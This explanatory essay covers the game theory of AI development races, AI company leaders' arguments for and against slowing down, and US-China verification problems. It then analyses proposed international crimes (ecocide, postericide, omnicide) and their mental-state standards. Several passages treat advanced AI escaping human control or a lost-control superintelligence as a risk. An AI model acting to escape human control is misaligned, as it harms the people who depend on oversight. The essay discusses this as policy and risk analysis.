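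In this example with invented numbers, two equally able teams race to build the technology. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0.2 if the other team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Cutting corners raises a team's chance of beating a careful rival from 50 to 70 percent, but if a team that cut corners wins, there is a 20 percent chance of disaster. If both teams cut corners, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. The table gives one team's average score.

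| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team is careful | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Team cuts corners | 0.62 | 0.48 |

The teams face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by cutting corners, whatever the other does, but when both cut corners, each scores 0.48 instead of 0.60 and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 20 percent.

The dilemma disappears if the teams dislike each other less. If a rival's safe victory is worth 0.5 instead of 0.2, cutting corners against a careful rival scores 0.71, while staying careful scores 0.75. Each team prefers to be careful as long as the other is, but would still cut corners if the other did. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would be a trust dilemma, because losing control would be so bad for both.

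In that paper's example, the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so building is the safer choice. Holding back would be safer if an agreement that each side could check brought the chance of China building one below 10 percent.

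Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic. Suppose that whoever deploys an advanced AI first wins *W*, the other side gets *S*, and both suffer an expected loss of *L* from a possible catastrophe. Deploying first is then worth *W* − *L*, and coming second is worth *S* − *L*. The difference is *W* − *S*, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. He finds a "suicide region" in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Minor disasters along the way don't stop them, because the winner still takes everything.

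The loss drops out only because Tan assumes that the race is under way and that if one side waits, the other will deploy. If waiting makes it less likely that anyone deploys, the loss matters again. Tan notes that in an earlier model of the choice before the race began, both sides could rationally hold back if they feared the catastrophe more than they wanted to be first. He proposes making developers liable for the damage and having the winner share the prize.

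Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes a rival more likely to race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) supports this with a laboratory experiment. Volunteers playing a racing game chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and took account of their opponent's earlier choices. Playing a game is very different from running a real laboratory or government, but if real rivals behave the same way, a company that pulls ahead to make the world safer may lead its competitors to develop the technology less safely.

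None of these models shows that racing is justified. In Tan's model, each player chooses rationally, but a planner who cared about everyone would make both wait.

### The AI companies' reasons

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. Dario Amodei later left OpenAI to found Anthropic as a more safety-focused alternative, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Two companies have therefore joined the race at least partly because their founders distrusted the companies already in it.

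Amodei (2026) makes the lesser-evil claim explicitly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay. He says Anthropic's founders thought they could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. The "race to the top", he says, meant setting an example that others would copy, and never meant rushing to build safe AI before others built unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice.

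This answers Glover's point about side effects by claiming a good side effect. But Amodei also admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", which raises the rival's risk from 20 to 25 percent in the worked example. He says setting an example works best from the lead but still works from behind. If so, Anthropic could have much of the good effect without trying to be first. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the race Amodei warns about.

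Anthropic's safety policy had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor and Transformer, a new version in February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This follows from the race argument, since a company that pauses while others are level with it mostly gives them the lead. But if every company adopted the same rule, none would pause in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

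In his September essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments later seek an agreement that includes authoritarian countries. He said this didn't mean halting training.

Employees had asked for something similar in July. Their letter, also called *Pacing the Frontier*, said the world "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list (2026). Criminal Law Library Blog notes that the letter asked governments to help prepare ways of keeping AI under human control, and didn't call for a halt. Employees who would be easy to replace may achieve more by signing a letter together than by resigning alone.

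Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the essay, as did Altman and Musk. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* also reports criticism. David Sacks, a frequent critic of Amodei, answered that companies worried about superintelligence could agree not to build it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the proposal a cartel. The American Conservative likewise argues that regulation would help Anthropic by burdening its smaller competitors.

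Competition law is a real obstacle because it restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. *Coordinated Pausing* describes several ways for developers to pause when a model proves dangerous, from voluntary pauses to legally required ones, and lists competition law as a difficulty. Amodei wants the government to grant an exemption. Altman replied that companies needn't wait for one before starting on safety commitments. If he is right, competition law is a weaker excuse for delay than Amodei suggests.

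Sacks's reply is fair in that a company that calls the present pace reckless can slow its own work without anyone's permission. But the reply ignores the problem in the racing models, where a company that slows down alone may lose its influence without making anyone much safer.

### China and the size of the lead

If the heads of the leading American companies all want to slow down, they can't easily justify their speed by pointing to each other, which leaves China as the justification. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026) quotes Amodei's warning in the September essay that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger". Amodei argues that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that if the Chinese projects avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily. He therefore thinks that democracies can slow down only by as much as their present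 lead.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but asks what a lead consists of. One country might have the best model while the other has more factories, robots or drones. He also says Amodei contradicts himself by warning that advanced AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey the Chinese government. If neither country could control the technology, it would matter much less which of them built it first. An overwhelming American lead might also frighten China into attacking before the lead became permanent.

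The American government has mostly favored speed. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), President Trump opposed slowing down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". In the Armstrong model, someone who believes this has maximum enmity, because a rival's victory is worth nothing to him. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. It adds that racing would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

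Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei wants to restrict the sale of advanced chips to China while asking it to cooperate. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't commit either of them to slow down.

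*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes four situations two countries might be in. In one, both find it rational to pause, and in another, both race. In a third, both would like to pause but each fears the other will cheat. In the last, which the paper calls Subversion, the leader would pause while the country behind races to catch up. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that Amodei's essay assumes Subversion and tries to solve it by cutting off China's chips. The article says that in the paper's model, Subversion ends when the country behind becomes more worried about catastrophe. Sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing might then do more good than withholding chips.

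Any agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. The New Indian Express compares a limit on AI's self-improvement with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Satellites could later count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Inspectors might be able to tell the difference if both governments let them inside.

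### Offering to stop if others do

A developer that says "we will stop if the others stop" has a better defence than one that keeps going, partly because the choice-of-evils defence requires the conduct to be necessary. A developer that has never asked its rivals to stop can't be sure that they would refuse. If it asks and they refuse, it has some evidence that stopping alone would achieve little. The offer is also evidence about its motives, since a developer that wanted only to win wouldn't want everyone to stop.

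But the offer doesn't reduce the danger until somebody accepts it. In the worked example, a newcomer with even odds of winning still leaves the risk at 20 percent if its offer is refused. A company also gives up nothing by making the offer if it is certain that nobody will accept. If several companies have made the offer, each has reason to think that the others would stop, and can no longer say that it has to race against them. They would then need to agree on a date for stopping and a way of checking that everyone had stopped. If a company kept avoiding those talks, its offer would be hard to believe.

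Amodei hasn't quite made this offer. His September essay listed several levels of possible cooperation with China, up to a full pause. But in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One reason he gave was the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, but he also cited AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. The last two reasons would still apply if every country agreed to stop, so his defence doesn't rest only on the race.

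In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound everybody. If he would, he is racing only because others are. Otherwise, he thinks the benefits alone justify the risk, and he would have to defend that view without mentioning China.

Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz doubts that the company would recognize that point when it came. The promise would be more convincing if Anthropic said in advance what evidence would make it stop, and let outsiders judge whether that evidence had appeared. The outside evaluators invited by Anthropic and OpenAI could judge this, but Mowshowitz reports that the companies aren't giving them all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

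## Ecocide and its mental-state standard

Racing to build a dangerous technology is not an international crime. The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, hardly applies in peacetime to someone who endangers the planet as a side effect of doing something else. The best-known proposal to change this would add a fifth crime, ecocide.

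The American biologist Arthur Galston seems to have been the first to use the word "ecocide", in 1970, during the Vietnam War. Lawyers proposed various definitions over the next fifty years. In late 2020 a campaign group, the Stop Ecocide Foundation, brought together twelve lawyers to write one that governments might accept. The foundation published their definition in *Independent Expert Panel for the Legal Definition of Ecocide* (2021), and it is the one now before the ICC's member states.

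### The definition, clause by clause

The panel defines ecocide as "unlawful or wanton acts" by someone who knows of a "substantial likelihood" that the acts will cause severe environmental damage that is either widespread or long-term.

These terms are broad. Severe damage includes "grave impacts on human life". Damage is widespread if it crosses a border or affects an entire species or a large number of people, and long-term if nature can't repair it within a reasonable time. The environment includes the biosphere, meaning all living things and the places they live. The panel had polluters in mind, but human extinction would presumably qualify, since humans are a species and part of the biosphere.

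Ecocide is an endangerment offence, so the damage doesn't have to happen. Mackintosh (2021), one of the panel's deputy chairs, was thinking of climate change when she added in *200 Words to Save the Planet* that prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that the harm would not have occurred without the defendant.

That would remove one of the main obstacles to charging oil companies with homicide, but the defendant must still know that severe damage is likely to result from *those acts*. An executive whose company has warmed the planet by 0.02°C could deny that the company's acts are likely to cause such damage. When a reader asked how there could be a crime that everyone is guilty of, Mackintosh replied that the damage threshold should exclude all but the really significant contributors.

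The acts must also be unlawful or wanton. An act is unlawful if it breaks national or international law. It is wanton if the person acts "with reckless disregard for damage which would be clearly excessive" compared with the expected social and economic benefits. The "clearly excessive" test is much like the Model Penal Code's requirement that a risk be "unjustifiable", but it is harder for prosecutors to meet, because damage that only slightly outweighs the benefits is not clearly excessive.

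### Why the panel departed from Article 30

Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets the mental state for any ICC crime whose definition doesn't specify another. The person must mean to engage in the conduct, and must either mean to cause the result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have read those words as requiring virtual certainty. Article 30 therefore covers roughly what the Code calls purpose and knowledge, and leaves out recklessness.

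The panel thought this too narrow, because people who wreck the environment seldom want to and often can't be sure that they will. Suppose a mining company's engineers report a 70 percent chance that a dam holding back toxic waste will burst. A director who reads the report and does nothing isn't virtually certain of a disaster, so he wouldn't be liable under Article 30. The panel instead proposed "recklessness or dolus eventualis", which would require awareness of a substantial likelihood of the damage.

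Article 30 allows such exceptions, but few exist. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Mens Rea and the Proposed Legal Definition of Ecocide* (2021), the lawyer Anastacia Greene finds them mainly in the rules for people in command. A military commander can be guilty of crimes by his troops that he should have known about, and a civilian superior can be guilty of crimes by subordinates if he consciously disregarded clear information about them. The states that drafted the Statute considered and rejected *dolus eventualis* as a general standard. Greene expects ecocide's lower standard to make the crime harder to adopt.

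The panel borrowed much of its wording from the existing war crime of launching an attack that does clearly excessive damage to the environment. But that crime requires knowledge that the attack *will* cause the damage.

### Heller's objections

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, responded the same month in *Skeptical Thoughts on the Proposed Crime of “Ecocide” (That Isn’t)*, published on Opinio Juris. He objected that what the panel calls "knowledge" is recklessness, as the panel admits in its commentary. He suspects that the panel avoided the word because the states that drafted the Statute had thought recklessness too low a standard for such serious crimes. He says that states are "not going to be fooled", so the panel should have argued openly for another exception.

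He is right that the standard is recklessness, which under the Model Penal Code includes being aware of a likely harm. But the wording is less misleading than he suggests, because a person can know that a risk exists. The ICC's rules on misusing flags of truce and similar emblems already require only that the person knew the conduct "could result in death or serious injury".

Heller also notes that recklessness and *dolus eventualis* differ because only *dolus eventualis* requires the person to accept the harm. He calls this a minor point, though it could matter a great deal to an AI developer who sincerely trusts that everything will turn out well. But the definition of ecocide itself mentions only knowledge, so the developer's optimism probably wouldn't prevent liability.

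Heller's main complaint is about the word "wanton". The panel defined it as reckless disregard, which added another mental element to the one it had just relaxed. Heller reads the definition as requiring the defendant to have been aware that the damage would be clearly excessive, and he thinks this would be nearly impossible to prove. On his reading, a mine owner who honestly believes that two hundred jobs justify destroying a river is innocent, even if few people share that belief.

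Van den Heede takes the same view in *Ecocide as the Fifth Core Crime in the Rome Statute* and thinks proof would be especially difficult if a government had studied the likely damage and issued a permit. Christina Voigt, a member of the panel, replied to Heller that the excessiveness test applies only to lawful acts, so if the mine breaks the law, the prosecution doesn't have to weigh the jobs against the river. Van den Heede answers that this doesn't help when there is a permit, because the permit usually makes the act lawful.

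The panel had good reason to include some test of this kind, because housing and transport links can do severe and lasting damage to the environment. Without the test, anyone who knowingly built a destructive motorway might be an international criminal. Heller finds the compromise indefensible because it allows people to destroy nature whenever they benefit enough. That disagreement matters less for human extinction, which would kill the people who were supposed to benefit.

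Heller offers two alternatives. One drops "unlawful or wanton" and makes it a crime to act while aware of the likely damage, whatever the benefits. The other keeps the comparison with benefits, but the test is whether a reasonable person would know that the damage was clearly excessive. Van den Heede thinks states would reject the second version because it lowers the standard even further. Yet it resembles the English test of recklessness since *R v G*, under which the court also decides what is reasonable.

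In November 2024 the Pacific state of Vanuatu circulated a more detailed draft, which appears in the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024) and moves towards Heller's second alternative. The court would decide for itself whether the foreseeable damage was clearly excessive. The prosecution would then have to show that the defendant recklessly disregarded this. The commentary says that "recklessly disregarded" includes people too indifferent to consider the matter.

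The mine owner could then no longer avoid liability by never thinking about the river. This is close to Lord Diplock's test in *Caldwell*, and it may leave the same gap. An owner who weighed the harm to the river against the jobs, and sincerely reached an absurd conclusion, hasn't clearly disregarded anything.

### A near certainty, a small chance and no inquiry

Suppose the definition were in force, and prosecutors charged three people.

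A factory owner pipes waste into a large lake shared by two countries, practically certain that it will kill nearly everything there. His state of mind would satisfy even Article 30. If the dumping is illegal, he is guilty even if engineers save the lake. If he has a valid permit, the prosecution must also prove that he acted wantonly, and he could cite the benefits of what the factory produces in his defence.

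A laboratory director releases a self-spreading organism to wipe out a crop pest. She believes there is a 2 percent chance that it will get out of control and kill everyone. With eight billion people at risk, that comes to 160 million expected deaths. An American court that used a sliding scale could easily find her reckless.

The ICC probably couldn't convict her. The Code requires a substantial *risk*, and a court can take a risk to include the size of the harm as well as its probability. The panel's definition requires a substantial *likelihood*, which in ordinary English is only a matter of probability. The size of the damage has its own separate threshold. If *P* is the probability the defendant knows of and *D* is the damage, the prosecution must show that

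*P* ≥ *t* and *D* ≥ *d*,

where *t* is the lowest chance that judges would call substantial and *d* is the least damage they would call severe. Increasing *D* doesn't lower *t*. If judges set *t* at 25 percent, the definition would cover someone who knowingly took a 30 percent risk of ruining a lake. It wouldn't cover the laboratory director, whether her organism might kill a thousand people or all eight billion.

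The possible damage is obviously excessive compared with the benefit of saving some crops, but showing that the director's act was "wanton" would not be enough to convict her. The prosecution must also meet the likelihood threshold, and it can't. Both of Heller's alternatives keep the phrase "substantial likelihood", so she would be acquitted under them too.

A 2 percent chance is hard to call a substantial likelihood under Article 22 of the Rome Statute, which requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and to resolve ambiguities in the defendant's favour. But the definition of ecocide gives no figure, and a contributor to the ICC Forum complains that its key terms lack objective limits, so a prosecutor could argue that what counts as substantial should depend on what is at stake.

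The prosecutor would have a better argument if the director repeated the release every year. The panel intended "acts" to include cumulative acts, and a 2 percent annual risk compounds to 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51 percent, over 35 years. Someone who planned to run such a risk for decades might therefore know of a substantial likelihood that someone running it once would not.

Drafters could close this gap by borrowing the word "could" from the rules on flags of truce. The difficulty is that almost any large project *could* do severe damage, so the comparison with benefits would then have to separate the criminals from everyone else. Killean, in *Should Ecocide Be Added to the Rome Statute?*, would make that comparison less demanding by considering a test of "unjustified risk", which some countries already use. She also suggests that some harms, such as the extinction of a species, might be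 criminal whatever the benefits. Neither change would catch the laboratory director unless drafters also relaxed the likelihood requirement. (Postericide, a separate proposal, deals directly with conduct that might bring humanity near extinction.)

The remaining defendant makes a new, long-lasting chemical and has never investigated what it does to the atmosphere. If the danger never occurred to him, he lacks the knowledge that the definition requires. Under Vanuatu's broad reading of "recklessly disregarded", his failure to think can count against him, but only when the court decides whether the damage would be excessive relative to the chemical's benefits. If he suspected a danger and avoided finding out, he is still probably innocent unless he thought serious damage was likely.

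A company leader might be guilty as a superior if he consciously disregarded information that his employees were committing ecocide. Van den Heede considers this the most realistic way to convict company leaders, which matters because the ICC can't try companies. But an employee must have committed ecocide, which requires knowing of the danger. If nobody at the company knew of the danger because nobody had asked about it, the leader couldn't be convicted this way.

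The British lawyer Polly Higgins's 2010 proposal, which started the modern campaign, would have convicted him without proof of a guilty state of mind. Killean sees the appeal of strict liability, since people mostly destroy nature in pursuit of something else, but she thinks it is hard to justify in a court that imposes severe punishment and stigma. She also mentions creating intentional, reckless and negligent versions of the crime with different penalties. That would at least allow a court to classify the manufacturer's fault, though she thinks it may suit national courts better than the ICC.

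### Other definitions and national laws

Other drafters have chosen different mental states. In 1985 Benjamin Whitaker, reporting to the United Nations, described ecocide as environmental damage done "deliberately or with criminal negligence". A later draft by the UN's International Law Commission covered only people who damaged the environment wilfully.

Belgium added ecocide to its criminal code in 2024. The offence requires a deliberate unlawful act by someone who knows that it causes serious, widespread and long-term damage. It would cover the factory owner if he had no permit. It would not cover the laboratory director, because she only thinks that a disaster is possible.

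The European Union's environmental crime directive, also from 2024, generally requires conduct to be unlawful and intentional, but for many offences serious negligence is enough in place of intention. This makes it easier to use against the chemical manufacturer, provided he broke a rule. Some of its basic offences cover conduct that is merely likely to do harm. But the more serious offences, which according to its preamble can include conduct comparable to ecocide, apply only once the conduct has caused widespread and lasting or irreversible damage, which is too late in the case of extinction.

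EU member states had until May 2026 to align their laws with the directive. According to Global Voices' *The ongoing efforts to get ecocide recognized at the International Criminal Court* (2026), campaigners count twelve countries that have criminalized ecocide or something equivalent, most recently Mauritius in April 2026. The Council of Europe, a larger body than the EU, has also adopted a convention on environmental crime.

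### The proposal before the ICC

Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding ecocide to the Rome Statute in September 2024, using the panel's definition word for word. The Democratic Republic of the Congo soon backed them. On 20 November 2026 Global Voices reported that the amendment was still pending.

Adopting the amendment would take the votes of two-thirds of the ICC's member states, which is 82 if the court has 123 members, as Global Voices reports. Even then, the amendment would bind only the members that accepted it. The court could not prosecute ecocide committed by citizens of members that refused, or on those members' territory. China, India and the United States don't belong to the court. Heller calls the exercise largely symbolic because he expects the states most likely to commit ecocide to decline the amendment.

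The crime of aggression shows how slowly such changes can take effect. Member states adopted the amendments defining it in 2010, and by November 2024 only 46 had ratified them. Several states then proposed widening the court's power over the crime, and the ICC Assembly of States Parties created a subgroup and scheduled up to two days of talks for 2027.

Campaigners are more optimistic. Jojo Mehta, who runs Stop Ecocide International, says the effort has "progressed at rocket speed", since hardly anyone had heard of ecocide a few years earlier (The Brussels Times, *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court*).

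But on 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the whole International Criminal Court, after earlier sanctions on individual judges and prosecutors. It is allowing certain dealings with the court for six months, which Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls an ultimatum to member states. Some members have reportedly considered limiting the court's power over citizens of countries that never joined, or exempting heads of state. Governments considering such limits seem unlikely to give the court jurisdiction over a new crime soon.

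The members' annual meeting opened on 30 November and was due to end on 7 December. Its main business included electing six judges and settling budgets, according to Mediafax's *Un român va conduce Adunarea care va alege șase judecători*. Supporters of the ecocide amendment could realistically hope for, at most, a formal process for discussing it.

ICC prosecutors are trying to make more use of existing crimes. In December 2025 they published a policy on environmental damage, and in September 2026 they said they had started applying it. Under that policy they might charge a militia that poisons a river to drive people off their land. A laboratory that endangered everyone by releasing an organism in peacetime would still fall outside the court's four crimes, unless the release was part of an attack on civilians or other conduct those crimes already cover.

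## Postericide and omnicide as proposed crimes

A laboratory director who knowingly took a 2 percent risk of killing everyone would probably be acquitted of ecocide, because 2 percent is hard to call a "substantial likelihood". The political theorist Catriona McKinnon had earlier proposed a crime, postericide, that fits the director's conduct more closely. *Endangering Humanity* (McKinnon, 2017) defines it as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity", so a person can commit it without causing any deaths.

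### Near extinction and extinction mechanisms

Population size alone doesn't determine whether humanity is near extinction. McKinnon imagines a benign AI that manages human reproduction so well that a handful of people could carry on indefinitely. But if a collider were going to create a black hole tomorrow, all eight billion of us would be near extinction today. Humanity can also be near extinction without its end being imminent. Our ancestors in East Africa may have numbered only 2,000 to 5,000, few enough for one epidemic to kill them all, yet small populations survived there for thousands of years.

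McKinnon concludes that what matters is whether an extinction mechanism is at work, which is her term for a process that could quickly reduce the population or kill everyone. The forbidden act is to create such a mechanism or make an existing one worse.

Following Henry Shue, McKinnon asks whether people understand the mechanism well and whether the conditions for it are accumulating, instead of requiring a numerical probability. This test suits climate change better than a laboratory accident. Biologists understand how organisms spread, but it isn't obvious that a single release counts as accumulating conditions, so even under her proposal the director might go free.

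### Why the wrong is to human security

McKinnon argues for punishing people who bring humanity near extinction without relying on the obvious reason, that extinction would be terrible. Derek Parfit thought extinction would be far worse than a war that killed 99 percent of people, partly because it would end the growth of knowledge. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagined learning that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your own death, and argued that much of what you do now would then lose its point. McKinnon thinks either of them may be right, but that international criminal law doesn't exist to protect knowledge or people's sense of purpose.

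She instead bases the crime on human security, meaning people's reliable access to food, health, physical safety and other things they need to live decently. Being safe now is worth little to people who can't expect to stay safe, and an extinction mechanism removes that expectation for people alive now and those born while it operates.

McKinnon is inclined to treat security as a public good that people need in order to enjoy their rights, rather than as a right everyone has and an extinction mechanism violates. She considers a case in which most people freely decide not to have children, so that humanity is near extinction within a century. If each person owed security to every other, the childless would be violating everyone's rights, including their own, and would have a duty to have children, which she finds hard to accept.

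This makes postericide easier to fit into existing law, but it leaves out much of what is distinctive about extinction. People who never exist have no security to lose, so the 10¹⁷ future lives in Kent's calculation don't count. McKinnon admits that a tyrannical world government could damage security on the same scale. She replies that different wrongs can damage the same thing, as drunk driving and medical negligence both threaten life. That is a good reason to allow a separate crime of postericide, but it doesn't show that postericide is worse than tyranny.

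### The comparison with drunk driving

McKinnon compares postericide to drunk driving. A driver over the alcohol limit is guilty even if he drove perfectly along an empty road. The prosecutor only has to show that his act was of a dangerous type. Legislators can set the limit using accident statistics and a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Similarly, a prosecutor in a postericide case would not have to prove that the particular act could have caused the danger.

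But a blood test measures something separate from the danger, whereas the type of conduct in postericide, "creating or worsening an extinction mechanism", describes the danger itself. A prosecutor could hardly show that an act was of this type without showing that it was dangerous. There are also no statistics on past human extinctions from which to set a limit.

Legislators could solve this by banning specific activities, such as building mirror bacteria, just as the German parliament banned street racing. But these bans would not cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

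### The president and the sunshade

McKinnon describes two imaginary cases in which postericide might occur, but doesn't say who would be guilty in either. In one, a narcissistic businessman who thinks climate change is a Chinese hoax becomes president of the United States. He withdraws the country from the Paris Agreement, the main treaty on limiting climate change. China then withdraws too, the agreement becomes useless, and the world eventually warms by 7°C. McKinnon says she wrote this example before Donald Trump became president-elect.

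A prosecutor would have to prove that the president's withdrawal made the warming significantly worse, even though part of its effect came through China's decision. The president's state of mind is a bigger obstacle. McKinnon describes a reckless person as conscious that the danger is impermissible, but a man who sincerely believes the danger is a hoax isn't conscious of it. Unless he suspected that the scientists were right and avoided listening to them, he is at most negligent, and postericide doesn't cover negligence.

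The other example involves solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In it, the world is 4°C warmer by 2100, and governments pay a fossil fuel company to spray the particles while they stop using fossil fuels. Temperatures stabilize within a decade, but emissions barely fall. Within fifty years a financial crash destroys the company and the spraying stops. Without the particles to offset it, warming quickly reaches 7°C or more.

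Nobody chose to stop the spraying, so a prosecutor would have to look at earlier decisions. Starting it may well have been the lesser evil, so the best targets are directors and ministers who knew that a sudden stop would be disastrous but did not arrange for anyone to take over if the company failed. Many of them would be dead by the time of the crash, but an endangerment offence would let a prosecutor charge them while the spraying was still working.

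### Attacking and endangering

McKinnon borrows R. A. Duff's distinction between attacking people and endangering them. A person who acts *in order to* impose an impermissible danger attacks those exposed to it, and a court can convict her only if it establishes her actual reasons for acting. A reckless person endangers people, and the court must ask which reasons she should have heeded.

Suppose a cult releases a virus to end the human race, and a company releases the same virus to kill rabbits, knowing that it might spread to people and kill them all. Both commit postericide, the cult by attacking humanity and the company by endangering it. McKinnon doesn't discuss whether the cult should receive a heavier sentence.

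On her wording, the purpose of an attack is to impose the danger, which need not involve wanting anyone to die. A government that keeps a world-destroying arsenal to frighten its enemies could therefore be attacking people even if it hopes never to fire, because it wants them to be in danger. Some forms of nuclear deterrence would then fall into the more serious category.

McKinnon's account of recklessness is narrower than the Model Penal Code's, which leaves the court to decide whether a known risk was justified. On her account, a reckless person must know both that the risk exists and that it is impermissible. An AI developer who admits to a 10 percent chance of extinction but sincerely thinks his work is worth the risk would not be reckless, however bad his reasons. It would be better to let the court decide whether those reasons justified the risk.

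McKinnon left the details of the mental element to a book she was planning for 2018, and the article doesn't explain why she excludes negligence. Negligence is seldom enough for an international crime, and she already has to defend including recklessness. Including negligence might also criminalize many people. She says that ordinary people don't act wrongly when their daily lives add to global warming, but a prosecutor could accuse many of them of failing to think about it.

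Still, excluding negligence leaves out some people who cause damage. Gillett, in *Human, all too human*, attributes most environmental damage to a lack of due regard for nature. People who know about the damage and don't care enough are reckless, but others never ask whether they are causing any. An offence of failing to carry out a required investigation would cover some of them without treating them like the cult.

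### Omnicide and crimes against future generations

Omnicide would be a much narrower crime than postericide, limited to the intentional destruction of humanity. Supporters of the proposed crime want a separate convention on it soon, because new technologies could allow many governments, groups and individuals to cause human extinction on their own.

Existing international crimes don't fit such an act well. Genocide requires an intention to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such, and someone who wants to kill everyone need not be targeting any group. A crime against humanity must further the policy of a state or an organization, so it would not cover a biologist working alone. A crime of "Mass Destruction", proposed in a piece published by JURIST (2026), would protect the conditions people need to survive, whatever group they belong to. But the proposal concerns civilians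 in armed conflict, and it also requires intent.

A country could already try the lone biologist for attempted murder, so an omnicide convention would mainly help by obliging other countries to cooperate. The convention's main limitation is that hardly anyone who endangers humanity wants to destroy it. Neither the president who thinks climate change is a hoax nor the company trying to kill rabbits would be guilty of omnicide.

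An older proposal, "crimes against future generations", covers a much wider range of conduct. It came from legal research commissioned in 2006 by the World Future Council, a foundation that campaigns for future generations. The definition in Jodoin (2010) lists ten kinds of act, including forced labour, large-scale embezzlement by officials and the destruction of a species. These acts would be international crimes if the person committing them knew of "the substantial likelihood of their severe consequences" for a group's long-term health, safety or means of survival.

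This resembles the mental standard for ecocide, but Jodoin says it would also be enough to knowingly take the risk that those consequences would follow in the ordinary course of events. If judges accepted this, they might be able to convict the laboratory director, but they might reject it because the definition itself mentions only a substantial likelihood.

Despite its name, the crime requires present harm to living people or to the environment. Jodoin acknowledges that this leaves out acts that affect only future generations. It could also leave out a dangerous experiment that does no harm until it kills everyone. The World Future Council's *Crimes against Future Generations* is looser and covers acts and threats that "could cause" serious and lasting harm. Its examples include both nuclear weapons and denying girls an education.

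| Proposed crime | Act | Mental state | Protected interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Postericide | Conduct fit to bring humanity near extinction | Intention or recklessness | Human security, now and in the future |
| Omnicide | Destroying humanity | Intention | The survival of humanity |
| Crimes against future generations (Jodoin's draft) | Any of ten listed acts | Knowledge that severe long-term consequences are substantially likely, or knowingly taking that risk | A group's long-term health, safety and means of survival |

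### Legal objections

People are entitled to know in advance what the law forbids. ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question* says a law against ecocide needs a clear threshold of gravity and a clear requirement of intent. Postericide is grave enough, but a company director couldn't easily tell whether her business was "fit to bring about" near extinction. McKinnon leaves open how to tell one postericidal danger from another. Jodoin's list gives people more warning, since he took most of it from acts that treaties already prohibit, at least in wartime.

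McKinnon also concedes that international criminal law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment. The closest she finds is torture, which is a crime whatever results from it. But two war crimes may be precedents. The environmental one, which the ecocide panel borrowed from, is complete as soon as the attack begins. The other covers medical experiments that seriously endanger a captive's health. Jodoin's draft borrows from both and extends them to peacetime.

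A different objection is that postericide has too many victims. The philosopher Larry May argues that international crimes generally harm humanity by attacking people as members of some smaller group, such as a religion. An attack on everyone wouldn't qualify, though May allows for possible exceptions, such as the bombing of Hiroshima. McKinnon rejects this part of his theory and prefers Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman's view that widespread or systematic violations of basic rights are enough for an international crime, whoever the victims are.

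Deciding which individuals to try is harder. Opinio Juris' *ICL and Environmental Protection Symposium* (2020) contrasts international criminal law's focus on individuals with "the systemic character of climate change". McKinnon replies that nearly every international prosecution has to link an individual to what a group did. But an oil executive controls only a small part of global warming, unlike a general who orders a massacre and largely controls what happens. Her reply is much stronger when one person's order is enough to cause the harm, as it might be for releasing an organism or launching missiles.

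### States outside the court's reach

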